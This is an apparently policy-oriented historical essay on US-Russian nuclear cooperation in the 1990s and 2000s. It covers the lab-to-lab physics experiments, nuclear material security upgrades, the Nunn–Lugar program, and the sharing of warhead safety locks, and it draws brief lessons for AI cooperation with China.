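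Los Alamos then had to find a lawful way to pay Sarov. The Energy Department would not let money budgeted for American nuclear weapons go to Russia, so Los Alamos used its director's discretionary research funds. It paid only when Sarov delivered a product or a result, so nobody could say that the Russians had misused an advance. Los Alamos did not ask what Sarov did with the money afterwards. The first contracts, signed in the autumn of 1992, provided $100,000 for a test of a large current generator at Sarov and another $100,000 for five of Pavlovskii's field generators, to be fired at Los Alamos. In January 1994 the directors signed an umbrella contract with a ceiling of $2 million. It settled the legal terms in advance, so a new project could start with a two-page order.

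Pavlovskii died in February 1993. The first experiment, planned for that summer, was delayed because Sarov was not ready, and Younger flew over to demand an explanation. As a consolation, the Russians took him through more fences than he could count to see the generator, a column ten feet tall. Technicians surrounded the visitors and bumped into anyone who strayed.

The two teams fired the explosive generator at Sarov on September 22, 1993. Petrukhin, who led the Russian experimental team, gives the date as September 21 in *Lab-to-Lab* (2010), but the technical report and the later joint history both give the 22nd. The generator built up a current in a coil. A foil fuse then burst and forced the current into the target, a thin cylindrical shell of plasma, and the current's magnetic field drove the shell inward. The aim, according to *Results of Russian/US high performance DEMG experiment*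 (1996), was to show that such a system could supply many megajoules of electrical energy to an experiment within microseconds.

Petrukhin remembers that the bunker was silent after the explosion until an American opened the steel box shielding the recording computer, looked at it and said "Yes!" Lindemuth (2017), in *Lab-to-Lab*, recalls Khariton telling the visitors that after so many years of bad relations "this work is extraordinary". The shot was a successful demonstration, but its main value was probably showing that Americans could bring their own instruments inside the fence at Sarov and leave with data.

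Later experiments had clearer scientific results. In December 1993, nine Russians worked inside the secured area at Los Alamos, where the teams used Pavlovskii's generators to measure how strong a magnetic field a high-temperature superconductor can withstand at different temperatures. Los Alamos was also planning Atlas, a large capacitor bank for implosion research, and wanted to know before it was finished how targets would behave at its upper limit. In tests in 1999 and 2001, Sarov's explosive generators supplied a comparable current of about 31 million amperes and drove a 50-gram metal shell to 12 kilometers per second, giving it 3.6 megajoules of kinetic energy. Some joint work went badly. Petrukhin describes a 1995 test whose results disagreed significantly with theory, and a 2002 shot on Atlas that failed when an insulator broke down.

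The two laboratories had completed more than 30 joint experiments by 2002, and the wider scientific program produced over 400 papers, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies. The physics was useful, and Hugh Casey of Los Alamos said the program was the only foreign exchange in his experience that brought more technical information into the United States than it sent out. It is much harder to say whether the program kept weapons scientists from emigrating. Hecker thought the danger had always been small because the scientists were patriots. He told Los Alamos Science in 1996 that he didn't "necessarily think" the program had converted them to civilian work.

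### From physics to plutonium

Hecker's main interest was the nuclear material. Material protection, control and accounting (MPC&A) covers the guards, locks, sensors and records that protect this material against theft and loss. American laboratories used fences and guards against outsiders, and computerized records and radiation sensors against their own employees. The Soviet system had excellent fences, but it relied on the secret police and harsh punishment to deter insiders. *Russian-American MPC&A* (Augustson and Phillips, 1996) put a typical Russian weapons scientist's pay at $30 to $50 a month, and such low pay made relying on deterrence look risky.

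The Russians were slow to discuss how they kept track of plutonium. In February 1992 Hecker asked how the institutes would respond if they had to confirm within hours that all their plutonium was in place, and nobody answered. Over the next year Ronald Augustson, a Los Alamos specialist in nuclear material accounting, gathered informally that the institutes had an enormous quantity of paper records that nobody checked. Managers had cared about meeting production targets, so they set surplus plutonium aside for a bad month and sometimes lost track of it. In June 1994 Hecker kept asking Belugin how Sarov would know if somebody had left with plutonium in a lunchbox. Belugin said it could not happen, then conceded "It's a problem," which he had not admitted to Hecker before.

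The American and Russian governments had been working to secure nuclear material since 1992 through the Nunn–Lugar program. They had two projects, a storage facility for material from dismantled warheads and better controls at civilian institutes, but neither had made much progress. Work on the storage facility stopped in December 1993. The following spring, the Senate Armed Services Committee questioned Charles Curtis, the new under secretary of energy, about reports of stolen material. The Natural Resources Defense Council, whose seismologists had reached Kazakhstan in 1986, had helped bring about the hearing.

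Hecker met Curtis shortly afterwards and presented a plan that engineers from Los Alamos and Sarov had suggested in January. Curtis found $2 million for it. Younger then telephoned Radi Il'kaev, a senior scientist at Sarov, who needed approval from Moscow and obtained it over a weekend. In June the directors signed six contracts in two days.

### What the laboratories installed

The first product was a working model of a secure storage site. Russians designed and built it at Sarov with American money, advice and equipment, and it was running by January 1995. It combined 39 systems, about half of them Russian.

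In the model, employees pass metal and radiation detectors and identify themselves with a badge, a number and the shape of their hand. They can enter a room only as a team of two handlers and one security officer. Every container has a bar code. When a team sends a container to another room, a computer sounds an alarm if it does not arrive in time. In the vault, each container sits on a tray that registers its weight.

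Because a thief could move a bar code to another container, the system also measures the contents. A quick reading of the gamma rays and neutrons coming from a container serves as its "radiation passport", which the computer compares with an earlier reading. A more careful gamma-ray measurement shows the proportions of the different isotopes. For plutonium, a neutron count then gives the total mass, in simplified form:

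m = N / Σ fᵢ sᵢ

N is the number of neutrons the material emits per second, fᵢ is the share of each isotope by mass, and sᵢ is the known number of neutrons a gram of that isotope emits per second. Uranium emits too few neutrons for this method, so uranium counters expose the material to a neutron source and measure the response.

The model was meant to persuade other Russian managers and protected no real material. In May 1995 Mikhailov had it set up beside his office in Moscow, where more than 100 officials and specialists saw it in a day.

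The Kurchatov Institute, a reactor research center about a dozen kilometers from the Kremlin, was a more typical site. Its Building 116 held uranium enriched to 96%, much of it in small pieces. When Hecker visited in June 1994, he found one guard without a rifle. The Moscow Times' *Nuclear Security Boost* cited a *Newsweek* report that the institute lacked inventory controls, a monitoring system and adequate fencing. An American official told the magazine that thieves could have backed up a truck to steal material.

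Sandia and the institute signed a contract for the building in October 1994 and finished the physical work in December. Workers cleared the bushes, put up fences and installed cameras and infrared sensors. They sealed every entrance but one and fitted the last with a booth that scans people for metal and radiation, checks their weight and locks them in if something is wrong. *The Experience of Russia and the United States in Cooperation* reports that the institute paid for almost all the construction and the American laboratories paid for the security systems. Antipov, Ponomarev-Stepnoi and Sukhoruchkin, who wrote the paper, worked at the institute and describe the project favorably, but the dates and equipment they give largely agree with the American version.

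Finding out exactly what nuclear material the institute had took far longer. In 1996 it had 30 active reactors, test assemblies and stores, and more than 1,500 types of nuclear material. Staff divided the site into 28 accounting zones, 13 of them in the highest American risk category for material outside weapon parts. They weighed and measured the contents, replaced containers, and added bar codes and seals that reveal tampering. They finished the inventory of plutonium and the more highly enriched uranium in 2003, nine years after the fence went up.

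Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory describes following a similar order at the sites where it worked, starting with barriers, alarms and basic portal monitors and later adding better pedestrian and vehicle portals. A reactor research facility in Obninsk, southwest of Moscow, had eight tons of plutonium and highly enriched uranium in tens of thousands of small disks. The disks' metal coating blocked enough radiation that a thief could have carried a few in a pocket. The laboratories installed a doorway monitor that could detect a single disk, and expected bar-coding every disk to take three years.

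By early 1996 the laboratory program included eight institutes under the atomic energy ministry, as well as the Kurchatov Institute. Mikhailov and the American energy secretary, Hazel O'Leary, had just agreed to open six more sites to the laboratory and government programs. The Russian Navy asked the Kurchatov Institute for help in 1995, and upgrades began in 1998 at stores of reactor fuel for the Northern and Pacific fleets. Antipov and colleagues say that all the navy's fresh, highly enriched fuel ended up in well-equipped facilities. Counts of sites and projects are a poor guide to how much of Russia's material became safer, because a site could join the program long before it had a complete inventory.

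### The laboratory and government routes compared

The table sets the laboratory program beside the government effort on nuclear material that began earlier.

| | Government route | Laboratory route |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | Nunn–Lugar law, November 1991 | Energy Department approval, spring 1994 |
| Start of work | Large negotiating meeting, March 1992; storage facility talks from August | Six contracts, June 1994 |
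| Early result | Storage facility work suspended, December 1993 | Model system at Sarov, January 1995; Building 116 upgrade, December 1994 |
| Money | Share of a $400 million annual fund for all Nunn–Lugar work | $2 million in 1994, $15 million in 1995, $45 million budgeted for 1996 |
| Who received it | Almost entirely American suppliers | Russian salaries, American salaries and equipment, in roughly equal parts |

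The 1996 figure is uncertain. Augustson and Phillips give $45 million for the laboratory program alone. In the round table published in the same issue of Los Alamos Science, Augustson divides what seems to be the same $45 million into $5 million for the laboratory program, $10 million for work with the Russian nuclear regulator and $30 million for the government program at civilian institutes. The laboratory and government programs were merging by then, which may explain the discrepancy, but the discrepancy makes it hard to check claims about which program achieved more per dollar.

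The laboratory route was clearly faster at the start than formal government talks, and participants credit the trust they had built in the physics experiments. Paul White of Los Alamos said that Russian officials were unwilling to admit a weakness in formal talks, and that parts of their government disagreed about who was responsible. American rules were also an obstacle, because the Defense Department wanted all the money spent in the United States, which left none to pay Russian workers or buy Russian equipment.

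But the slower government program had prepared the way for the faster laboratory program. Augustson and his colleague Mark Mullen met their partners from Sarov in August 1992 at a government meeting in Omaha about the storage facility. That October, at a seminar funded by Nunn–Lugar, Mullen sketched a computerized accounting system on a napkin for one of the Sarov partners. By the time Curtis approved the laboratory program, the engineers had been discussing its design for almost two years. Hecker also thought that without the political cover of Nunn–Lugar, the scientists would have been accused of making policy.

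The tasks also differed in size, since equipping a model and one building is easier than building a national store for dismantled warheads. Joseph Pilat, a policy specialist at Los Alamos, added that the Russian bureaucracy was at least as much to blame for the stalemate as the American one.

"Bottom-up" also describes only part of what happened. Scientists supplied the plan and the personal contacts, but the program started because Curtis could find money and Moscow could approve the work in a weekend. This supports the argument that state programs benefit from having an identifiable person who can approve work. It is weaker support for having a single counterpart, since the Kurchatov Institute had been independent of the atomic energy ministry since 1992 and the navy belonged to another ministry. The laboratories had to make separate arrangements with each.

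A private group again started before the national laboratories. The Kurchatov Institute began designing a computerized accounting system with a private American research institute in September 1993, eight months before the laboratories' specialists arrived. The large-scale work still needed government money and the laboratories' experience with weapons material.

Outside reviewers mostly agree with the participants, but they are not fully independent. Matthew Bunn, who had helped shape the early cooperation as a White House adviser, reviewed Hecker's collection of memoirs for *Physics Today* in 2016. He wrote that material security had moved at a "glacial pace" until trust between the laboratories allowed the breakthrough of 1994. Roth, who worked in the Harvard project that Bunn led, reached a similar verdict on the book in *The Era of U.S.-Russian Nuclear Cooperation* (2016). The Russian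 co-editors had withdrawn from the English edition because of political tension, so its framing is Hecker's. Contracts and installation dates are strong evidence that the laboratories moved quickly, but the claim that trust was the main cause rests largely on the testimony of people who were proud of that trust.

### Access, upkeep and control from Washington

Russia never gave the Americans free access. At some sites it accepted equipment but would not let Americans install it. Critics in the United States called that a failure and wanted to cut off funding, since nobody could confirm how the Russians used what they received. John Shaner of Los Alamos replied that a facility director who watched the systems being installed was becoming more enthusiastic, and that this was better than never meeting the director. Both points seem right, but a director's enthusiasm is weak evidence that material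 is secure.

The Russian navy limited how many Americans could visit its sites and required secrecy. Byron Gardner, who led the American upgrade team, said in Hecker's collection that the team could not discuss the work even with colleagues at the laboratories. The team protected unclassified Russian information as if it were secret. On these terms, the Americans eventually worked at sites that stored warheads. Roth considers this a great risk for the Russian naval commander to have taken.

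One project tried to give both countries equal access. Beginning in 1994, Sandia and the Kurchatov Institute set up remote monitoring at two stores of highly enriched uranium, one at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States and one at the institute in Moscow, so that each country could watch the other's material. But the project covered only these two stores, and the rest of the program consisted mainly of Americans helping to secure Russian sites.

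Maintaining the security systems was a concern from the beginning. Augustson and Phillips expected American funding to continue until 2002, when Russia would have the people and equipment to carry on alone. Pilat was less sure in 1996 that Russia would pay to keep the systems working, and compared the program to "plugging our fingers in a dike". American funding continued well past 2002. When nearly all nuclear cooperation ended after 2014, Vladimir Yuferev, a Sarov engineer who had helped start the program, predicted that Russian spending on nuclear security would fall.

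Washington's control grew along with the budget. In 1994 Curtis told Hecker that Los Alamos should lead the other laboratories and do "the right thing". Responsibility for the government program moved from the Defense Department to the Energy Department in fiscal 1996. At first this spread the laboratories' methods, including contracts that paid Russians directly. By 2000 the Energy Department had a formal agreement with the Russian Defense Ministry, followed by protocols on access and the handling of information. In a review of its work with Russian institutes, Sandia National Laboratories listed export controls, procurement restrictions and "extensive procedural delays" among the obstacles. *U.S.-Russian teamwork kept nuclear weapons safe*, an article by veterans of the exchanges published by Stanford's CISAC, blames Washington for adding legal and bureaucratic requirements, and Moscow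 for increasingly resisting the presence of American technical staff.

Some of that supervision addressed a reasonable concern. Pilat pointed out that many Americans doubted that healthy Russian weapons laboratories served their country's interest. Money for physics at Sarov helped keep together a team that could design new warheads. Shaner answered that Russia would have weapons and plutonium for a long time whatever the United States did, and that it would be foolish to lose the people who knew how to look after them.

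## The Nunn–Lugar threat reduction program

The laboratory projects in Russia were part of a much larger American aid effort, centered on the Cooperative Threat Reduction program. The program is better known as Nunn–Lugar, after its sponsors, Senators Sam Nunn, a Democrat, and Richard Lugar, a Republican. It paid to destroy missiles, submarines and bombers, to move and guard warheads, and to give weapons scientists civilian work. The best reason to doubt that the 1990s are a useful precedent for AI is that Russia was poor and the United States was paying for this work.

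### The law of 1991

The Soviet Union had about 27,000 nuclear weapons when it broke up, according to *With Courage and Persistence* (Harahan 2014), the Defense Department's official history. Most were in Russia, but the weapons left in Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus would have made those countries the third, fourth and eighth largest nuclear powers. One rocket army, spread across Ukraine and Belarus, had more than 1,300 warheads.

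After a failed coup in Moscow in August 1991, many in Congress feared that the chain of command over Soviet nuclear weapons would collapse. According to *Nunn-Lugar Cooperative Threat Reduction Programs* (Woolf 2002), a report for Congress, they worried that leaders of the republics or rogue commanders might take control of warheads, that thieves might sell nuclear material, and that unpaid experts might sell their knowledge.

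Congress approved the program in November as part of the *Conventional Forces in Europe Treaty Implementation Act of 1991*, which became law on December 12. Congress let the president transfer up to $400 million from the existing defense budget, so the program had no new money at first. It also asked that the program use American technology and technicians where feasible, and allowed repayment in oil or minerals.

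Before a country could get help with destroying weapons, the president had to certify that it was committed to six things:

- spending substantial resources of its own on the work
- forgoing military modernization beyond "legitimate defense requirements", and not replacing the weapons of mass destruction it destroyed
- keeping material from old warheads out of new ones
- helping the United States verify the destruction
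- complying with arms control agreements
- respecting human rights, including those of minorities

These conditions were looser than they look. The president only had to certify a commitment, and nobody had defined a legitimate defense requirement.

### How the money reached projects

The State Department first negotiated an "umbrella agreement" with each country, which set the legal status of American staff and the customs rules for their equipment. Russia signed in June 1992, Belarus that October, Ukraine in October 1993 and Kazakhstan in December 1993. The Russian agreement also protected the US government and its contractors from almost all liability for accidents, as Horner and Collina explain in *Nunn-Lugar Program Scaled Back*. Without this protection, a company that cut up missiles or handled rocket fuel abroad could face ruinous lawsuits, and only the host government could waive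 its own claims.

The two governments then agreed on individual projects. The Defense Department gave Congress at least 15 days' notice before committing money. It hired American firms and paid them as the work progressed, often over several years.

The program started slowly. In July 1992 the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, reported in *Russian Nuclear Weapons* that most of the $400 million was not yet tied to any project. The government spent less than $30 million in the first year. After three years it had spent about a tenth of the $1.2 billion available, and its authority to spend another $329 million had lapsed. Woolf attributes the delay partly to the first Bush administration, which considered the program premature, and partly to the difficulty of finding out who was in charge in the new states.

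Some early choices were also haphazard. The first shipments included bulletproof blankets, secure canisters and improved rail cars for moving warheads back to Russia. Heather Wilson, a critic whom Woolf quotes, wrote that this list came largely from "notions picked up from cocktail party conversation" with Russian delegates.

Spending accelerated after the Defense Department set up a separate office for the program in 1994. By January 2002 the program had spent about $2.4 billion, 57% of it in Russia and 23% in Ukraine. The wider effort, which by then included programs at the Energy and State Departments, eventually cost over $1 billion a year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nonproliferation and Threat Reduction Assistance* (2012).

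As late as 1994, GAO found that nobody had checked whether the recipients were using the aid as intended, and Congress then demanded a full accounting. GAO's 2001 report, *Cooperative Threat Reduction*, judged the Defense Department's oversight adequate but still found procedural limitations.

### What the program destroyed

The table gives figures from the Defense Threat Reduction Agency's *Nunn–Lugar CTR Scorecard* (2013), the final count before the Russian umbrella agreement expired.

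| | Total around 1994 | Eliminated by May 31, 2013 | Target for 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warheads (deactivated) | 13,300 | 7,616 | 9,265 |
| Intercontinental ballistic missiles | 1,473 | 926 | 1,288 |
| Missile silos | 831 | 498 | 652 |
| Submarine-launched missiles | 936 | 695 | 748 |
| Missile submarines | 48 | 33 | 40 |
| Bombers | 233 | 155 | 155 |
| Nuclear air-to-surface missiles | 906 | 906 | 906 |

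The program mostly destroyed missiles, silos and submarines, and helped to transport and guard the warheads. A "deactivated" warhead had not necessarily been dismantled. Russian officials insisted that they could take warheads apart themselves. Critics in the 1990s complained that the program had not led to a single warhead being verifiably dismantled, and the Clinton administration replied that this had never been the aim.

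The program's most important result was probably that Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan gave up all their nuclear weapons. Each had promised in 1992 to return them to Russia, then hesitated, partly because of the cost of scrapping missiles and bases. They went ahead after the Clinton administration offered to help pay. The last warheads left Kazakhstan in 1995, and Ukraine and Belarus in 1996.

It is hard to tell how much of this the money achieved. GAO reported in 1995 that the aid delivered had generally had little material effect, and most projects had barely begun when the three countries made their decisions. The administration answered that the promise of aid had mattered. But Ukraine also received reactor fuel and security assurances from Russia, the United States and Britain, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Fact Sheet on WMD Threat Reduction Efforts*. (Russia broke its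 assurances in 2014.) Russia itself had begun scrapping missiles under the START I arms control treaty before much American help arrived.

### Seventeen years at Degelen Mountain

The Soviet Union set off 209 nuclear explosions in tunnels under Degelen Mountain, part of the Semipalatinsk test site in Kazakhstan. Full-scale tests scattered any leftover plutonium through tons of rock, but some small safety experiments and failed tests left plutonium that a thief could recover. *Plutonium Mountain* (Harrell and Hoffman, 2013) reports a very uncertain official American estimate that there was enough of it for about a dozen bombs.

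In 1993 the United States began a $6 million project to seal the tunnels so that nobody could resume testing there. The rules limited how far inside the Americans could explore, and the project did nothing about the plutonium. Meanwhile, local people who had lost their jobs were digging up copper cable and steel rails to sell. When they found a sealed tunnel, they drilled in from above.

Danny Stillman, an intelligence specialist at Los Alamos, visited the test site in 1995 and proposed a cleanup that he thought might cost up to $1 million. Nothing happened until January 1998, when a Kazakh metallurgist, Kairat Kadyrzhanov, told Hecker about the scavengers. Hecker visited in April, expecting "guys on camels pulling on copper cables," but found miles of trenches that only heavy excavators could have dug.

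The Kazakhs did not know where all the plutonium was, and the Russians, who had carried out the tests, would not share the details. In July Hecker went to Sarov and raised the subject with its director, Radi Il'kaev, at an informal evening meeting. "You left some stuff there," Hecker said. Il'kaev replied that Russia was finished with Semipalatinsk and never wanted to go back, but Russian scientists who had worked on the tests eventually helped.

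The United States, Russia and Kazakhstan relied on informal agreements between fairly junior officials. Nunn–Lugar paid for the work because only the United States could afford it, Hecker (2023) recalls in *The Human Dimension to Kazakhstan's Plutonium Mountain*. Workers filled parts of the tunnels and nearby boreholes with a special concrete, and in October 2012 the partners unveiled a monument to mark the end of the work. It had cost $150 million, more than Stillman's early estimate, though that estimate was probably for a much smaller job.

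Harrell and Hoffman call the informal approach effective but slow. Scavengers broke into two of the vessels that had contained experiments, apparently without taking any plutonium. The governments kept the International Atomic Energy Agency out because they feared leaks, which left doubts about whether the material can safely stay where it is. American money was essential, but the engineers also needed Russian knowledge of the tests. Hecker got access to that knowledge through people he had known for years. Harrell told Johnson that trust between rival countries' scientists was important "but not sufficient".

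### Paying weapons scientists to do civilian research

In 1992 the United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia agreed to set up the International Science and Technology Center in Moscow. Sarov's previous director had dismissed the center as nearly worthless. A sister center in Kyiv followed. The Carnegie Corporation's *Machine-Gunning Mosquitoes* (2016) quotes Glenn Schweitzer, the Moscow center's first director, who remembered a country where scientists were driving taxis and little-known foreign companies were hiring weapons experts.

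Scientists proposed a civilian project through their institute, and their government had to approve it. American officials then screened it for scientific merit and possible military uses. For example, they turned down a proposal for a rocket that could launch several satellites at once because the same technology could launch several warheads. At least half of the team normally had to be senior weapons scientists. The center paid the scientists directly, at $20 to $22 a day, tax free, when the average Russian wage was about $4 a day.

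GAO's review of the program, *Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2001), found that about 6,500 senior scientists worked on American-funded projects in 2000, or between 9% and 22% of the estimated 30,000 to 75,000 in the former Soviet Union. Three quarters of them spent four and a half months or less of that year on the projects, and auditors had no right to ask what they did the rest of the time. The State Department also had to trust the scientists' governments that the scientists were weapons experts. Four biological institutes under the Russian Defense Ministry never submitted a proposal, though they may have been among the most worrying.

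The centers followed their own monitoring procedures, and GAO found that they corrected problems auditors identified. In 2004 a White House assessment, *Detailed Information on the Nonproliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction Expertise Assessment*, rated the State Department's work in this area "Moderately Effective", with full marks for purpose and 60% for results. As with the joint physics program, nobody can say how many scientists would otherwise have sold their skills.

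Private companies could also sponsor projects that interested them commercially. By March 2001 they had provided $9.3 million, or about 3%, of the two centers' $328.5 million in project funding. Governments provided nearly all the rest, presumably because companies could not profit from preventing missile designers from working for countries such as Iran.

### The objections in Congress

The most persistent complaint was that American aid helped Russia rearm. "If we are giving them this money, it is freeing up other money," Representative Gerald Solomon said in 1996, while Russia was building new missiles. Donald Rumsfeld made a similar argument in January 2001, shortly before he became defense secretary.

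Nunn replied that Russia received equipment and expertise, which it could not turn into cash for other weapons. This does not really answer Solomon, because a government that gets free help with scrapping missiles can spend its savings on something else. Supporters argued more convincingly that Russia would otherwise have put off the scrapping and modernized its forces anyway, so there were no savings to spend. But Clinton officials did not dispute that Russia could probably meet its START I obligations alone, and claimed only that American help made the reductions faster and safer. Some savings probably did go to the Russian military, but they seem unlikely to have mattered more than destroying hundreds of missiles sooner, though that is a matter of judgment.

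Limited access to Russian sites, which also hampered the laboratories' work, was a more serious problem. Some Russian officials would open their sites only in return for equal access to American ones. The United States allotted $330 million to build a long-delayed storage facility at Mayak, in the Urals, for plutonium from dismantled warheads. GAO then found that Russia had given no clear assurance that the plutonium would come from weapons that had threatened the United States. Congress refused to pay for a second wing until the two countries agreed on how to verify the plutonium's origin.

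Others thought the program wasteful, and early critics suspected that most of its money went to plane tickets and hotel rooms. In 1999 GAO found that Russian institutes had received only about a third of the money in an Energy Department program for weapons scientists, and had lost part of that to taxes and fees. Congress gradually barred the Defense Department's program from paying for officers' housing, job retraining and the conversion of arms factories. It also refused to fund a Russian plant for destroying chemical weapons in its 2000 and 2001 budgets.

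Some experts thought the United States was spending too little. In January 2001 a task force under Howard Baker and Lloyd Cutler called the possible theft of Russian weapons or material the most urgent unmet threat to American security. It recommended spending $30 billion over ten years on the Energy Department's programs.

### How the cooperation ended

Russia grew richer and less willing to accept the terms of 1992. A dispute over liability almost prevented renewal of the umbrella agreement in 2006. On October 10, 2012, Russia announced that it would not renew the agreement again, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Reducing Cooperative Threat Reduction* (2012). Moscow complained that the program exposed military secrets and that the United States treated Russia as a charity case, as Digges (2013) reported for the environmental group Bellona.

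The agreement expired on June 17, 2013. A narrower replacement, signed three days earlier, allowed work on the security of nuclear material to continue but ended American help with destroying missiles and chemical weapons. The Russian Defense Ministry withdrew from the program. Under the replacement, Russia could also take a liability claim to court if 90 days of talks failed to settle it.

The replacement lasted about eighteen months. After Russia seized Crimea in 2014, the United States cut off cooperation on nuclear energy. In December, Congress voted to withhold the $92.3 million requested for nuclear security work in Russia. That month, Russian officials told the Americans in Moscow that most joint work would stop. According to Bellona, the two sides signed a three-page declaration on December 16 ending the work on New Year's Day. Matthew Bunn told PRI (2015), an American broadcaster,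 that during such a crisis it was "no longer politically sustainable" for Russian leaders to present their country as weak and in need of help.

Arms Control Today (2015) reported that upgrades at eight Rosatom sites were unfinished. Russia said it would pay for the remaining work itself. A few projects continued for a time, including the return of Soviet-supplied uranium from other countries and work at the Kurchatov Institute. In 2016 Russia suspended an agreement on disposing of plutonium and another on nuclear research. Roth notes that the suspensions had little practical effect because hardly anything was still happening under the agreements.

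By 2026, almost none of the joint work inside Russia appears to survive. The science center moved from Moscow to Kazakhstan, and Nunn–Lugar became a global program that now works with more than 30 countries, largely on biological laboratory safety and disease detection. Russia, which once approved and joined similar biological projects, now spreads disinformation about them, according to the Defense Department. The Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation* finds that the treaties limiting the two arsenals have also ended, with no replacements in sight.

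### Did it all depend on Russian weakness?

Much of the Nunn–Lugar program depended on Russia's shortage of money. Russia accepted foreign contractors at its missile bases, and gave up its right to sue them, when it could not easily pay for the work itself. Harahan records that Russian requests for help increased after the ruble collapsed in 1998. As the economy recovered, Russian leaders increasingly objected to receiving aid, a change the Arms Control Association links to the recovery. Between two rich countries, the missile destruction, the science center's salaries and most of the new security equipment at Russian sites would probably not have happened on the same scale or as early.

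Other parts of the record do not fit this explanation. The 1988 test measurements were made when the Soviet Union was still a superpower and took no American aid. Sarov also first offered to do joint physics research before the Soviet collapse, and both Russian design institutes let individual Americans inside their fences in 1990. American money later paid for the joint physics research, but PONARS Eurasia reports that specialists in both countries considered the relationship equitable because their scientific strengths were comparable.

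Russians sometimes helped the Americans, even in the aid projects. In the 1990s Russian experts found a serious bug in American software for tracking nuclear material, which could make material disappear from the records. Bunn, who describes this in the Belfer Center's *Rebuilding U.S.-Russian Nuclear Security Cooperation*, wanted the two countries to replace aid with joint research, visits to each other's sites and confidential advice on improvements. Rosatom said in January 2015 that it was ready to resume work on an equal basis.

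The two governments had already tried something similar in September 2013, when they signed an agreement on nuclear research three months after letting the umbrella agreement expire. The new agreement could have covered further work between the laboratories, which suggests that Russia objected more to receiving aid than to contact with American scientists. But the Ukraine crisis began within months, and no joint research took place under the agreement. Ending the financial imbalance removed one source of resentment but did not protect the cooperation from a political dispute.

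China in 2026 is much closer to the Soviet Union of 1988 than to the Russia of 1992. It does not need American money to secure its computers or pay its engineers, so Washington cannot buy access to Chinese AI programs as it bought access to Russian missile bases. The exchanges between equals are therefore the more relevant precedent, but a much smaller one, because most of Nunn–Lugar's successes came from work that the United States funded.

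## Sharing ways to keep warheads safe

In the most sensitive of the exchanges between equals, which ran from 1995 to 2005, American and Russian weapons engineers compared ways to prevent the accidental detonation, theft and unauthorized use of warheads without revealing how their weapons worked. The United States has given this kind of help to some nuclear powers and refused it to others. Its choices suggest which safety methods a government can share with a rival, and what has to happen before it shares them.

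### Locks and sensors

A permissive action link (PAL) is a coded lock that prevents anyone from using a nuclear weapon without authorization. The American program grew out of a December 1960 tour of NATO bases by members of Congress and Harold Agnew, a Los Alamos physicist. They found allied aircraft ready to take off with American bombs, and little to stop them except a young American sentry with a rifle. Agnew took the problem to Sandia, and in June 1962 President Kennedy ordered locks for American weapons deployed with NATO forces in Europe.

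Some early models were mechanical combination locks that blocked access to a part the crew needed. With electromechanical models, the crew plugged in a control box and entered a four-digit code, and a small motor closed a switch in the arming circuit. A thief with unlimited attempts at ten seconds each would need about 14 hours on average to find the right code among the 10,000 possibilities. Later versions use codes of up to 12 digits and shut down after a few wrong attempts. If a 12-digit lock allowed ten attempts, the thief's chance of guessing the code would be one in 100 billion.

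A thief could bypass an external lock by opening the weapon and powering the firing circuit directly. Designers therefore moved the lock inside the weapon, among parts that nobody can reach without breaking something essential.

Environmental sensing devices mainly guard against accidents. They keep the arming circuit open until the weapon has gone through the motions of a real delivery, such as the spin of an artillery shell or the long acceleration of a missile. A missile warhead can carry a damped weight on a spring that responds only to sustained acceleration. In effect, it measures the total change in speed:

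Δv = ∫ a dt

A warhead that falls 10 meters onto concrete hits the ground at about 14 meters per second. If it stops in five milliseconds, it decelerates at nearly 300 times the acceleration of gravity, far more than a missile launch produces, but its speed changes by only 14 meters per second. A missile that accelerates at five times the acceleration of gravity for a minute gains about 3,000 meters per second. A switch set to close after a change of 1,000 meters per second would therefore close during the launch but not during the fall.

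Modern American weapons also have "strong links", which keep electricity away from the detonators until the links receive a pattern of signals that a short circuit is very unlikely to produce. "Weak links" fail early in a fire and leave the weapon inert before the strong links can melt.

An engineer can explain how a combination lock works without giving much away, because the code can stay secret. A lock built into a weapon is harder to discuss safely because it also has to resist somebody with tools, and a diagram of how it interrupts the arming circuit would show a thief where to cut. A rival would also learn something about the firing system from the diagram, and perhaps how to disable the weapons. The country receiving the lock worries that a foreign design might contain a hidden way to switch off its arsenal.

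### Ding's theory of what a government can share

*Keep your enemies safer* (Ding, 2024) argues that this difference in complexity helps explain why the United States shared some of these technologies and withheld others. Earlier explanations focused on the political drawbacks of helping a rival and the risk of spreading weapons technology. Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, does not dismiss these explanations but thinks they overlook an engineering problem.

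The government that invented a simple device can share it just by announcing the idea, because a foreign weapons institute can copy the device once it knows that it exists and roughly what it does. Sharing a complex device also requires passing on tacit knowledge, the know-how that people pick up by working together and cannot fully write down. Engineers have to discuss particular problems at length, and each answer may come close to revealing a secret. In Ding's account, they can do this only if they have met often enough to understand what the other side is asking and to trust that it is not trying to learn something else.

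Russian officials described both parts of this problem in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *A Roundtable Discussion on the Warhead Safety and Security Exchange Agreement* (2023). In 1995 an American asked Lev Ryabev, the deputy minister of atomic energy, what worried him most about maintaining Russia's weapons without test explosions. Ryabev answered "People," explaining that designers with no experience of testing would not recognize which small changes in an aging weapon were dangerous. Arkady Brish, a veteran designer at VNIIA, recalled being told before he lectured at Sandia that he could explain broad approaches but should not go into details.

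Ding tests the theory on four cases, using archives and interviews with people in senior positions.

| Recipient | Technology | Earlier contact between engineers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, 1961–63 | Basic locks | Very little | Shared |
| China, 1990s | Complex devices | Recent and limited | Withheld |
| Pakistan, 1998–2003 | Complex devices | Very little | Withheld |
| Russia, from 1994 | Complex safety and security methods | Extensive | Shared |

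### The Soviet Union and Pakistan

Kennedy's advisers wanted the Soviet Union to have locks too, since an unauthorized Soviet launch could start a war as easily as an American one. In December 1962 John McNaughton, the Pentagon's chief lawyer, described the new devices in a speech at an arms control symposium in Michigan. The United States shared the idea of a coded switch and the news that American commanders were willing to accept one, but it supplied no hardware and sent no engineers.

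The speech came two months after the Cuban missile crisis, so hostility between the governments did not prevent this kind of sharing. The archives contain much more evidence of what the Americans intended than of what the Soviets did with the information. Soviet weapons later had coded locks, but the Soviet government trusted its officers so little that it might well have installed them without the American information.

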